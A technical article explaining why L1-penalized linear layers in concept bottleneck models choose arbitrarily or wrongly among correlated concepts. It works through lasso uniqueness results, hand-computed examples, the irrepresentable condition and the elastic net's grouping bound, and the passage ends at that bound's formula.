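# Unstable selection among correlated concepts in L1-penalized classifiers

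## Sparse classifiers over concept scores, and why the scores are correlated

A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two steps. It first scores the input on each of a list of human-readable concepts, such as "striped" or "has hooves", and then computes the class from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues named the design in 2020. In many later versions, the second step is a linear classifier with only a few nonzero weights per class, and people read those weights as the reasons for the prediction.

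That reading is less reliable when several concepts carry nearly the same information. A sparse classifier needs only some of them, and the ones it keeps can change with the training sample, the random seed or the strength of the sparsity penalty, while the accuracy hardly changes. This behaviour is well known in statistics from the lasso, a regression method closely related to the second step of concept models.

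### One image, from pixels to a reason

Given a photograph of a zebra, an image network with a concept layer on top returns one number per concept, the concept score. Before fitting the final layer, the builder standardizes each concept score to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training images, so a score of 2.5 for "striped" is two and a half standard deviations above the average. The final layer has one weight for each pair of class and concept. For the class "zebra", it multiplies each concept score by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It does the same for every other class and predicts the class with the highest total.

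Suppose that only three concepts have a nonzero weight for "zebra": "striped" at 0.9, "hooves" at 0.4 and "a grassland" at 0.2. These three are the selected set for the class. If the photograph scores 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 on them, the products are 2.25, 0.60 and 0.10, and "striped" supplies about three quarters of the total. A reader turns this into the sentence "it is a zebra because of its stripes". (The example is a stock one in the field; De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, also use it to explain what a concept is.)

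Published models produce such sentences in the same way. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker for which "a red head" makes the largest contribution. A concept with a below-average score can also contribute, and the paper prints it with "NOT" in front. In this example, the absence of "a rosy breast" counts toward the woodpecker. For a whole class, the paper shows the weights themselves. In its model of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon", and colour concepts distinguish the two classes.

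### The objective and its notation

The lasso is linear or logistic regression with an extra charge on the sum of the absolute weights, the L1 penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression charges for the squared weights instead, and this shrinks them without removing them. The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, mixes the two charges. For a final layer with weights W and constants b, it solves

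$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(Wz_i+b,\;y_i)\;+\;\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\right]$$

Here z_i is the list of concept scores for training image i, y_i is its class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the right class a low probability. The squared term is the sum of all squared weights, and the last term is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The number λ sets the total strength of the penalty and α sets the L1 share, so α = 1 is the lasso. Writing the two strengths separately is often easier, with λ₁ = λα for the L1 part and λ₂ = λ(1−α) for the ridge part.

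This form of the penalty comes from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, who also built GLM-SAGA, the solver that later concept models use. In each update, the solver first moves the weights a step of size γ in the direction that lowers the loss. It then moves every weight toward zero by γλ₁, sets any weight that would cross zero to zero, and divides the rest by 1 + γλ₂. With γλ = 0.1 and α = 0.99, for example, a weight of 0.3 drops to 0.201 after the subtraction and 0.2008 after the division, while a weight of 0.09 becomes zero. Oikarinen and colleagues write the ridge term without its square, but they fit their layer with GLM-SAGA, whose division by 1 + γλ₂ corresponds to the squared form.

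A solver of this kind usually fits models at many values of λ. GLM-SAGA starts with a λ so large that every weight is zero. It then lowers λ in small steps, starting each fit from the previous solution, and ends with nearly all concepts in use. These models form the regularization path. Wong and colleagues use 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, down to a thousandth of the starting value. The builder then picks one model from the path by its accuracy or by the number of concepts it uses. The path is practical to compute at scale because the solver runs on a graphics processor. On 50,000 small photographs with 2,048 features each, it took 33 minutes, while the standard package, glmnet, took almost 13 hours.

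### Why builders want few weights, and how few

Wong and colleagues replaced the dense last layer of ordinary networks with a sparse one, using the networks' own features rather than named concepts. They argued that nobody can inspect the dense layer, which in an ImageNet network connects 2,048 features to each of 1,000 classes. They found that about 20 features per class are enough for an accurate layer. To check how much of the model's behaviour the most prominent features account for, they kept only the ten largest weights per class. Accuracy fell from 74% to 58% with the dense layer, but only from 72% to 70% with the sparse one. A list of top features is therefore a fair summary of the sparse layer but not of the dense one.

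In their test with people, crowd workers saw five randomly chosen features that a layer used for some class, shown as pictures with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked, from three photographs, the one they thought the model had given the highest probability for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer, where guessing gives 33%. This is good evidence that people can follow a sparse layer, but it doesn't show whether other features would have served as well as the selected ones. The workers judged one fitted sparse layer, and they might have done as well with another that had kept a proxy, meaning one of several features or concepts whose scores carry nearly the same information about a class.

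Concept models adopted the solver and, in several cases, its settings. For Label-Free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues set α = 0.99 and tune λ until each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights. On ImageNet, this leaves 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights nonzero. Accuracy drops moderately, from 74.09% with a dense final layer on the same concepts to 71.95% with the sparse one.

Thirty concepts are still a lot to name in one sentence. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, cut the final layer of a Label-Free CBM for 200 bird species down to the five largest weights per class, and 49% of its predictions changed. An explanation that names only the top five concepts of such a model therefore leaves out much of what decides the outcome. *VLG-CBM* instead fixes the number of effective concepts in advance, defined as the average number of nonzero weights per class, and reports accuracy at 5 and averaged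 over six levels from 5 to 30. To reach the target, it follows the regularization path, takes the model with the nearest count, and deletes the smallest weights until the count is exact. Whether the last few concepts are selected therefore depends on the size of their weights as well as on the penalty.

Srivastava and colleagues give a second reason to keep the number of concepts small. They prove that a layer of random, meaningless concepts can reproduce any linear classifier on the underlying features once it has as many concepts as there are features. High accuracy with many concepts is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. With five concepts per class, random concepts reach only 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while VLG-CBM reaches 88.6%.

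The practice has not changed much since. De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from inside a trained network instead of from a language model's list, but they still fit the final layer with GLM-SAGA at α = 0.99 and tune λ to a target sparsity. For that α they cite Wong and colleagues, who state it in the set-up of their speed tests. At α = 0.99, λ₁ is 99 times λ₂, which weakens the ridge term's tendency to spread weight over correlated concepts.

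### Where the correlation comes from

Some of the correlation comes from the concept lists themselves. Oikarinen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They asked each question twice and pooled the answers. GPT-3 gave similar answers for related classes, worded slightly differently each time. For CIFAR-10, the pooled list contained both "4 wheels" and "four wheels", "the ocean" and "the sea", and "a street" and "a road".

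Rewording the list so that every phrase had its own meaning would not remove all the correlation, because features of real things occur together. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of birds with grey wings, which tend to have grey tails. In chest X-rays, patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. They describe the concepts in CUB, the standard bird dataset, as strongly correlated, and those in dSprites, a synthetic set of simple shapes, as weakly correlated. If almost every grey-winged bird in the training photographs has a grey tail, the photographs give little reason to prefer one concept to the other.

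The way a model computes the scores adds to this. Label-Free CBM takes its targets from CLIP, a model that maps images and phrases into one shared vector space. The target score of a concept is the dot product of the image's vector with the phrase's vector. All the concepts thus read the same image vector, each along its own direction. If t_j and t_k are the vectors of two phrases and Σ is the covariance matrix of the image vectors, the correlation of the two scores is

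$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{t_j^{\top}\Sigma\,t_k}{\sqrt{(t_j^{\top}\Sigma\,t_j)(t_k^{\top}\Sigma\,t_k)}}$$

Phrases with nearly the same vector get nearly the same scores, but phrases with different vectors can also get very similar scores if the images vary mostly along a direction both phrases share.

Label-Free CBM learns a linear map from the features of a second network, the backbone, to concept scores that imitate CLIP's. The final layer receives these scores instead of CLIP's own. For ImageNet, the backbone supplies 2,048 features and the model has 4,505 concepts. A linear map cannot add dimensions, so at least 2,457 of the concept scores are exact linear combinations of the others. These dependencies involve groups of concepts and do not make any particular pair highly correlated. However, they allow many different sets of weights to give identical predictions, so the choice among them depends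 on the penalty.

Finally, a concept predictor can learn a feature that tends to appear with its concept instead of the concept itself. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of photographs. If a model predicts the colour of a bird's tail by looking at the tail, covering the tail should change the score much more than covering an unrelated part. On CUB the two changes were almost equal, at 0.113 and 0.107 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.053 and 0.052 for Label-Free CBM. In one example, the model still predicts the tail colour with the tail covered, and the researchers conclude that it infers the colour from the head or body. The ordinary model showed a wider gap (0.144 against 0.095) on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts are separate objects such as bowls and spoons.

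Raman and colleagues also prove that such shortcuts can be accurate. When other concepts predict a given concept well enough, there is a low-error predictor for it that uses only those concepts. If a dataset has cherries but no strawberries, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always coincide, so a predictor of either one also predicts the other. The theorem shows only that such predictors exist, and the masking results are the evidence that trained models come close to them. Relying on these shortcuts strengthens existing correlations among the scores the final layer receives. If the model predicts tail colour from the wings, its scores for "grey wings" and "grey tail" will agree even for an unusual bird with grey wings and a brown tail.

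### What the similarity filters remove

People who build these models know about the duplicates and filter them. Oikarinen and colleagues compare phrases by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and combine the results of two text encoders. They delete any concept with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name or above 0.9 to a concept already on the list. For CIFAR-10, the 0.9 rule removed ten phrases, including "4 wheels" and "the ocean". For ImageNet, it removed about a third of the phrases that passed every other filter as near-copies of others on the list, reducing the number of concepts from 6,515 to 4,380.

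The paper also shows a model without any filters, in which the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belong to "cars", "car" and "a car". The final layer therefore does not always reduce a group of near-duplicates to one.

The filters leave many proxies in place. In the weight diagrams that Oikarinen and colleagues publish for randomly chosen classes of Places365, a dataset of scenes, "seats for legislators" appears beside "rows of seats for legislators". Srivastava and colleagues print a Label-Free CBM explanation of a bird photograph in which the absence of "white and black coloration" contributes 1.66 and the absence of "a black and white color scheme" contributes 1.01. When they limit the same kind of model to five concepts per class, the second phrase remains, contributing 0.61, but the first, which had contributed more, no longer appears. This is a single photograph, but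 the two phrases mean the same thing, and a reader would have no idea why only one of them remained.

De Santis and colleagues merge concept names only above a similarity of 0.98, aiming to catch only duplicates and synonyms. Their threshold is not directly comparable with 0.9 because they use a different text encoder.

A stricter threshold would remove more synonyms but not the other sources of correlation, because these filters compare the phrases and not the scores that the penalty acts on. The formula for ρ shows how much the similarity of two phrases can differ from the correlation of their scores. Two phrase vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the variance of the image vectors is nine times as large along the direction midway between the phrases as along the direction that separates them, the two scores have a correlation of 0.93. A filter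 set at 0.9 still keeps both phrases, because their cosine similarity is only 0.5.

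## Why the L1 penalty keeps one correlated concept, and when it keeps the wrong one

Suppose "a street" and "a road" get exactly the same score on every image. For some class, the final layer could give them weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.5. The class total is the same each time because the two weights multiply the same score and add up to 0.6. The L1 penalty is also the same, since the absolute weights add up to 0.6 too. Only a split with opposite signs, such as 0.8 and −0.2, has a larger penalty. The lasso therefore has infinitely many solutions here. A ridge term would single out the equal split, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. This is the simplest instance of the grouping effect that Zou and Hastie (2005) described in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*.

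Without a ridge term, the result depends on the solver. A solver that adjusts one weight at a time puts the whole 0.6 on whichever concept comes first in the list. GLM-SAGA updates all the weights together. Starting from zero, it gives both concepts identical updates, so each ends at 0.3. With the same data and the same λ, a reader could therefore see either one reason for the class or two.

### When the lasso has more than one solution

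Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, showed how much the solutions of a single lasso problem can differ. If there is more than one solution, there are infinitely many. They all make the same predictions on the training data and have the same sum of absolute weights, and no two give a variable opposite signs, but they can use different variables.

Tibshirani gives an example with five data points and ten variables, in which the fourth variable is exactly the average of the second and third. Two algorithms, run on the same data at the same λ, returned different solutions. One gave variables 2, 3 and 4 the weights 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497. The other gave them 0.869, 0.624 and 0, which is the result of adding half of the fourth variable's weight to each of the other two. Tibshirani then computed the range of each weight across all solutions. Variable 2 ranges from 0.25 to 0.87,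 so every solution includes it, and he calls it indispensable. Variables 3 and 4 can each have zero weight, but not both in the same solution. A variable is indispensable only for a given dataset and value of λ, so the term is a much weaker claim than calling a concept decisive for a class.

A tie like this can occur only if, after some sign flips, one of the variables in contention is a weighted average of the others, with weights that add up to 1 (some may be negative). If the variables have a continuous distribution, the probability of that is zero. Tibshirani concludes that the lasso solution is then unique with probability one, regardless of the number of variables and samples, and he extends the result to logistic regression. *On the Uniform Generic Uniqueness of the LASSO Estimator* (Chrétien and Darses, 2011) proves uniqueness for every λ at once from a condition on the variables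 alone, so the result covers a whole regularization path.

The L1 solution is generally still unique when concept scores are exactly dependent, as the ImageNet scores of a Label-Free CBM are. Many sets of weights then give identical predictions, but they generally differ in their sum of absolute weights, and the penalty selects the set with the smallest sum. A tie would require one concept's direction in feature space to be a weighted average of others, and nothing in training favors that. Exact ties are more plausible when concepts take only the values 0 and 1. For example, the columns for "red fruit" and "circular fruit" would then be identical in the dataset without strawberries. Even in that case, any positive ridge term makes the solution unique, and the usual setting of α = 0.99 includes one.

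When concept scores are continuous, the lasso has a unique solution even at a correlation of 0.999, and every solver that converges will find it. The selected concept can still change between training sets because a different set of images can have a different solution. Some papers incorrectly attribute this instability to non-uniqueness. For example, *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) states that the lasso solution is not unique when the relevant variables are highly correlated, and that the lasso then selects one of them at random.

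### Two correlated concepts, worked by hand

Two concepts are enough to show how a small change in the data produces a large change in the weights. To keep the algebra simple, replace the classifier by a linear regression with squared-error loss, and standardize the label as well as the two concept scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the concepts, c₁ and c₂ their correlations with the label, and w₁ and w₂ their weights. The lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ₁(|w₁| + |w₂|), and at the minimum

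$$c_1-w_1-\rho w_2=\lambda_1 s_1,\qquad c_2-\rho w_1-w_2=\lambda_1 s_2$$

Here s₁ is the sign of w₁ if w₁ is nonzero and some number between −1 and 1 if w₁ is zero, and s₂ is defined the same way for w₂. The left side of each equation is the covariance between the concept and the residual, which is the part of the label that the model leaves unexplained. The absolute value of this covariance is λ₁ for a selected concept and at most λ₁ for an unselected one, so adding an unselected concept would reduce the loss by no more than it would increase the penalty.

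Suppose that both weights are positive, so that s₁ = s₂ = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes λ₁, and adding them gives the total weight:

$$w_1-w_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho},\qquad w_1+w_2=\frac{c_1+c_2-2\lambda_1}{1+\rho}$$

Two positive numbers cannot differ by more than their sum. If the expression for the difference between the two weights exceeds the expression for their sum, the assumption that both weights are positive was false, and the concept with the weaker correlation drops out.

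Suppose ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.47 and λ₁ = 0.1. If both weights were positive, their difference would be 0.03/0.05 = 0.60 and their sum would be 0.77/1.95 = 0.39, which would make the weight on concept 2 negative. Concept 2 therefore gets a weight of zero, and the first equation gives concept 1 a weight of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The leftover covariance of concept 2 is 0.47 − 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.09, just under the threshold of 0.1. If c₁ and c₂ are swapped, concept 2 gets the weight of 0.40 and concept 1 gets zero.

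Concept 2 predicts the label almost as well as concept 1, but a reader who sees only the first model would conclude that concept 2 does not matter. A model fitted to the original data using only concept 2, at the same λ₁, gives it a weight of 0.37 and explains 21% of the label's variance, against 24% for concept 1. The predictions of the two models have a correlation of 0.95.

The weights are so sensitive because of the division by 1 − ρ, which at ρ = 0.95 multiplies any gap between c₁ and c₂ by 20. For the lasso to keep both concepts with positive weights, the gap must be smaller than (1 − ρ)(c − λ₁), where c is the larger of the two correlations. In the example, this limit is 0.02. Lowering λ₁ raises the limit, but never above (1 − ρ)c, which is 0.025 here, so with a gap of 0.03, concept 2 cannot get a positive weight at any penalty strength. It gets a nonzero weight only when λ₁ falls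 below about 0.0026, and that weight is negative even though the concept's correlation with the label is 0.47. In an explanation based on that model, the presence of concept 2 would count as evidence against the class.

The L1 penalty can also drop a concept and keep a much weaker one. If a third concept has a correlation of 0.15 with the label and none with the other two concepts, it receives a weight of 0.05 at λ₁ = 0.1. The explanation then includes it and leaves out concept 2, whose correlation with the label is three times as large. This happens because concept 1 already explains most of what concept 2 could, but none of what the third concept does. A concept with zero weight therefore adds little to the selected ones, but it may still be a good predictor by itself.

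### How often another sample gives another answer

How easily c₁ and c₂ could swap order in practice depends on how much the estimated gap between them varies. Suppose that 0.50 and 0.47 are the true values and the builder has n training images. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (Schneider and Ewald, 2017) uses the fact that, for fixed scores and normal noise of variance σ², the noise in the products of scores and labels is also normal, with the covariance pattern of the scores. The estimated gap therefore varies around 0.03 with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

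With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.032, slightly more than the gap, and the order reverses in about 17% of samples. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the order reverses in about 0.1%. The concepts explain a quarter of the label's variance, so σ² = 1 slightly overstates the noise. With σ² = 0.75, the order reverses in 14% of samples at n = 100 and 0.03% at n = 1,000.

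The selected set can also change without a reversal, because the lasso keeps both concepts when the estimated gap is below about 0.02. By the same approximation with σ² = 1, the possible outcomes at λ₁ = 0.1 have these probabilities:

| Training images | Only concept 1 | Both concepts | Only concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% | almost never |

Even with 1,000 images, then, about one sample in six has a different selected set from the one that the true correlations imply.

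Correlation has two opposite effects on this calculation. Two similar concepts share most of their noise, which makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but dividing by 1 − ρ enlarges the noise that remains. As long as both concepts are in the model, the difference between their weights has a standard deviation of σ√(2/(n(1 − ρ))). For a given σ, the precision therefore depends on n(1 − ρ) rather than on n alone. The course notes *HDS6 penalized regression* give a closely related rule for regression without a penalty: reaching the same precision with two variables of correlation r takes 1/(1 − r²) times as many samples as with uncorrelated ones, or about ten times as many when r is 0.95.

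More data can therefore separate two concepts that really differ, if their correlation is not too close to 1. Separating near-synonyms may require more images than the builder can get. Suppose two concepts each have a correlation of 0.50 with the label and 0.9999 with each other, and the builder has 10,000 images, so n(1 − ρ) = 1. At λ₁ = 0.1, the lasso keeps both in only about 22% of samples, and in the rest it drops one or the other with equal probability. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a result of this kind for two equally good proxies. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) builds on their theorem and notes that it concerns a model with only three variables. Correlation alone can make selection unstable, even in a concept model with many more images than concepts.

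### A mistake that more data does not correct

In the cases so far, the lasso has at worst replaced a concept with a near-equivalent. With three concepts, even an arbitrarily large sample can lead it to select one that has no effect on the label.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, established when this happens. They assume that the label is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus noise, and that all other variables have a true weight of zero. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ the correlations between the irrelevant and the relevant ones, and β₍₁₎ the true nonzero weights. Their irrepresentable condition is

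$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\,\right|<1$$

for every irrelevant variable. To check it for one such variable, regress it on the relevant variables, flip the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative true weight, and add up the results. The total has to lie between −1 and 1.

The threshold of 1 follows from the equations for two concepts. Suppose the lasso selects exactly the relevant variables, with the right signs. Each of them then has a leftover covariance of λ₁ times its sign. An irrelevant variable is a weighted sum of the relevant ones plus an unrelated part, so in a large sample its leftover covariance is λ₁ times the total just described. If that total exceeds 1 in size, the leftover covariance exceeds λ₁, which is the most an unselected variable can have, so the correct model is not a solution. Changing λ₁ does not help, because it scales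 the leftover covariance and the limit equally.

Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed number of variables, the probability of finding the right variables with the right signs approaches 1 if the condition holds with some margin and the penalty changes with the sample size at a suitable rate. They also prove that this probability does not approach 1 if the condition fails, even if someone could pick the best λ from each sample's whole regularization path with hindsight.

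In their example, X₁ and X₂ are independent with variance 1, and a third variable summarizes them:

$$X_3=\tfrac{2}{3}X_1+\tfrac{2}{3}X_2+\tfrac{1}{3}e$$

The term e is independent noise with variance 1, so X₃ also has variance 1. The label is 2X₁ + 3X₂ plus noise and doesn't depend on X₃ once X₁ and X₂ are known. For example, X₁ could be the score for "a long bill", X₂ the score for "webbed feet" and X₃ the score for "a water bird". The coefficients from regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂ add up to 4/3, so the condition fails. In Zhao and Yu's simulation with 1,000 samples, the lasso selected X₃ first and never removed it.

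With unlimited data, one can compute the path by hand. The covariances of the three variables with the label are 2, 3 and 10/3, so the summary has the largest and enters first. For the same form of the objective as in the two-concept case, but with the label in its original units, the weights are:

| λ₁ | X₁ (a long bill) | X₂ (webbed feet) | X₃ (a water bird) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
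| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| True weights | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When λ₁ is below 2/3, the weight of X₃ is 3λ₁, so it is zero only when λ₁ is zero. When λ₁ is above 2/3, the classifier leaves out "a long bill", although the label depends on it.

In the row for λ₁ = 1, the penalty favors the summary, X₃, because using it reduces the total absolute weight. The selected model explains 79% of the label's variance with absolute weights that sum to 2.6. Weights of 1 on X₁ and 2 on X₂ would explain exactly as much, but they sum to 3. One unit of weight on X₃ replaces two thirds of a unit on each of X₁ and X₂, or 4/3 units in total. This reduction outweighs the extra noise in X₃. Comparing the two models' accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because they fit equally well.

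The selection depends on the signs of the true weights as well as on the correlations. Zhao and Yu ran the same simulation with true weights of −2 and 3, as for a bird with webbed feet and a short bill. The two coefficients of X₃ then cancel, the condition holds, and a suitable λ gives the correct selection. The same summary concept can therefore displace the real reasons for one class but not for another.

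The broader categories on GPT-3's concept lists are good candidates for X₃. A category such as "a water bird" is not a synonym for any single feature, so a similarity filter is unlikely to delete it.

This failure cannot occur with only two concepts. If one is relevant and the other is not, the total in the condition is ρ or −ρ, whose absolute value is below 1 unless the two concepts are identical. Zhao and Yu note that the failure also cannot occur with a single relevant variable among any number of others, provided that no correlation comes arbitrarily close to 1. The smallest case of lasting error therefore has two relevant variables and one irrelevant variable. A larger sample makes the wrong selection more certain in this case, although it helps in the two-concept example.

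If some concepts are exact combinations of others, as they must be in the ImageNet model, there can be models that the lasso cannot produce, whatever the labels. For example, removing the noise e from the summary and standardizing it again gives X₃ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2. The lasso then cannot select only X₁ and X₂, both with positive weights, because X₃ would have a leftover covariance of 1.41λ₁, which the optimality conditions forbid. Schneider and Ewald prove in general that the scores and the penalty alone can rule out certain models.

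### How often the condition fails

Checking the irrepresentable condition directly requires knowing which concepts are relevant, but Zhao and Yu give simpler conditions that guarantee it. One is that every pairwise correlation stays below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, where q is the number of relevant variables. The limit is 0.11 for five concepts per class and 0.017 for thirty, roughly the number Label-Free CBM uses. Zhao and Yu say that the limit becomes too small to meet in practice when q is large. The irrepresentable condition can still hold when correlations exceed this limit, for example when all the variables have the same positive correlation with one another, even a high one.

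To see how often the condition fails, Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and assumed that all true weights were positive. With 32 variables, the condition held in 83% of the matrices when 4 variables were relevant, in 22% when 8 were, and in 3% when 12 were. With 256 variables, it held in 20% when 32 were relevant, and in none of the 1,000 matrices when 64 or more were. These percentages do not apply to concept models, because concept scores do not have random correlations, but the trend is discouraging for models with hundreds or thousands of concepts and dozens of nonzero weights per class.

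Meeting the condition narrowly is not much better than failing it. In another simulation, Zhao and Yu used 100 samples and 32 variables, 5 of them relevant. They generated 100 random designs, drew new noise 1,000 times for each, and counted how often any λ on the path gave the right variables with the right signs. The lasso nearly always succeeded when the total in the condition was below about 0.8, and almost never did when it was above about 1.3. In between, the success rate climbed steeply as the total fell past 1. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) makes the same point about a generalized form of the condition, which correlated variables easily violate and which may hold by so small a margin that correct selection remains hard. For example, with five relevant variables and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the total is 0.978. The lasso will find the right variables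 given enough images, but it may need far more than anyone has.

These calculations use squared-error loss, whereas concept models use cross-entropy, but the structure of the problem is the same. *On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators* (2013) states an irrepresentable condition for a general class of losses, replacing the correlations with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the true weights. *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ₁-regularized logistic regression* (2010) assumes a similar condition for L1-penalized logistic regression. In logistic regression, each image counts in this matrix in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability of belonging to the class. Images near p = 0.5 count most, so the correlations that matter for "zebra" are those among zebras and animals that look like zebras. Two concepts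 with a modest correlation over the whole dataset may be nearly interchangeable among those animals.

Zhao and Yu's theorem assumes that true weights exist, but a weighted sum of concept scores does not determine whether an animal is a zebra. For a concept model, the defensible definition of a wrong concept is therefore based on prediction. A selected concept is wrong if it would not improve the predictions of a model that had the other relevant concepts at their full, unpenalized weights. By this definition, "a water bird" is wrong in the example, even though it accurately describes the bird.

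Zhao and Yu trace the failure to shrinkage. The lasso makes the weights of relevant variables too small, and correlated irrelevant variables then enter the model to compensate. They therefore suggest penalties that shrink large weights less, although these make the optimization problem harder. They also mention a method that uses the lasso only for an initial selection, then searches the selected variables for the best subset. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) addresses the same problem, that the lasso may fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones it correlates with. It proposes penalizing the variables unequally, according to a ranking of their predictive power that accounts for the correlations.

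### Selection class by class

A concept model usually has many classes, and its final layer turns the class totals into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each total and divides by the sum over all classes. Write p_ik for the probability that the model gives class k on image i, z_ij for the score of concept j on that image, and w_kj for the weight. Setting the slope of the lasso objective to zero gives one condition for each pair of class and concept:

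$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{ij}\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]-p_{ik}\bigr)=\lambda_1 s_{kj}$$

The bracket is the residual for class k, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for images in the class and the negative of the predicted probability for all other images. As before, s_kj is the sign of w_kj, or a number between −1 and 1 if that weight is zero. The elastic net adds λ₂w_kj to the right side.

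Each class thus has its own residual and its own test for every concept. The classes affect one another through the probabilities, which must sum to 1, but the penalty on one class's weights does not depend on which concepts the other classes use. For example, the total penalty is the same whether "zebra" and "tiger" both have a weight of 0.5 on "striped", or "zebra" has 0.5 on "striped" and "tiger" has 0.5 on "a striped pattern".

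Two classes can therefore end up with different proxies for the same property. Suppose that concepts 1 and 2, the earlier pair with a correlation of 0.95, have correlations of 0.50 and 0.47 with the first class, and 0.47 and 0.50 with the second. If each class had its own lasso regression at λ₁ = 0.1, the first would keep only concept 1 and the second only concept 2. Someone comparing the two lists of reasons would think the classes differ in a property that they share. The five-concept bird model that kept only one of two phrases for black-and-white colouring could just as well keep the other for another species.

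The concepts selected for a class also depend on which other classes are in the dataset. If the only other animals are horses, "striped" separates zebras from everything else. Adding tigers makes "striped" less informative and "hooves" more useful. Because the residual for "zebra" changes, the concepts selected for it can change even though the zebra photographs are the same.

Softmax also brings back a form of non-uniqueness. Tibshirani's extension of his theorem requires a strictly convex loss, and the softmax loss is not strictly convex in the class totals, because adding the same amount to every total leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a model with only two classes, a weight of +0.6 on "striped" for "zebra" gives the same probabilities as a weight of −0.6 for "horse", or +0.3 and −0.3. All three have the same L1 penalty, so the penalty does not determine whether stripes count as evidence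 for "zebra", against "horse", or both.

With many classes this ambiguity usually disappears. Shifting a concept's weight by the same amount in every class makes every zero weight nonzero, which raises the penalty for those classes. If more than half the classes have a weight of zero for the concept, this increase outweighs any saving in the rest. Sparse models with hundreds of classes easily meet this condition for most concepts, and a ridge term removes the ambiguity whether or not the condition holds. Two classes can still use different proxies, even when the solution is unique.

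## How the elastic net shares weight among correlated concepts

The standard remedy for the lasso's arbitrary choices among correlated concepts is to add a ridge term, which gives the elastic net. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes the elastic net as overcoming this shortcoming. Whether it does depends on the size of the ridge term relative to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the concepts. At the usual settings for concept models, the ridge term is often too small to keep a second concept.

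### Why duplicates get equal weights

Suppose "a street" and "a road" have identical scores and nonnegative weights that total 0.6. Only the ridge term then depends on how the weight is split. The sum of squares is 0.36 if one concept has all the weight, 0.26 for a split of 0.5 and 0.1, and 0.18 for an even split. The same small change in weight changes the square of a larger weight more than that of a smaller one, so moving a little weight from the larger to the smaller reduces the sum of squares until the two are equal.

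Zou and Hastie prove that every strictly convex penalty gives identical variables equal weights. If two identical variables had different weights, replacing both weights with their average would lower the penalty without changing the predictions, so the original weights could not have minimized the objective. In the elastic net, any positive ridge penalty λ₂, however small, is enough to make the weights equal. Breheny's university lecture *Stability and the elastic net* works out the case of two duplicates that match the label exactly. Each gets the weight (1 − λ₁)/(2 + λ₂) if λ₁ is below 1, and zero otherwise.

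### A limit on the difference between two weights

Concept scores are rarely identical, so the useful result is the one for a correlation below 1. Let r_i be the residual for image i. For every selected concept j, the optimality condition from the previous section sets the average of z_ij r_i equal to λ₁s_j + λ₂w_j. Subtracting the same condition for another selected concept k, whose weight has the same sign, cancels the L1 terms:

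$$\lambda_2\,(w_j-w_k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_{ij}-z_{ik})\,r_i$$

The right side cannot exceed the typical size of z_j − z_k times the typical size of the residual, both measured as root mean squares. For standardized scores with correlation ρ, the first is √(2(1 − ρ)). If the label is standardized too, the second is at most 1, because a model with all weights at zero already achieves 1 and the fitted model cannot do worse. This gives Zou and Hastie's bound in the solver's notation:

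$$|w_j-w_k|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}\;=\;\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

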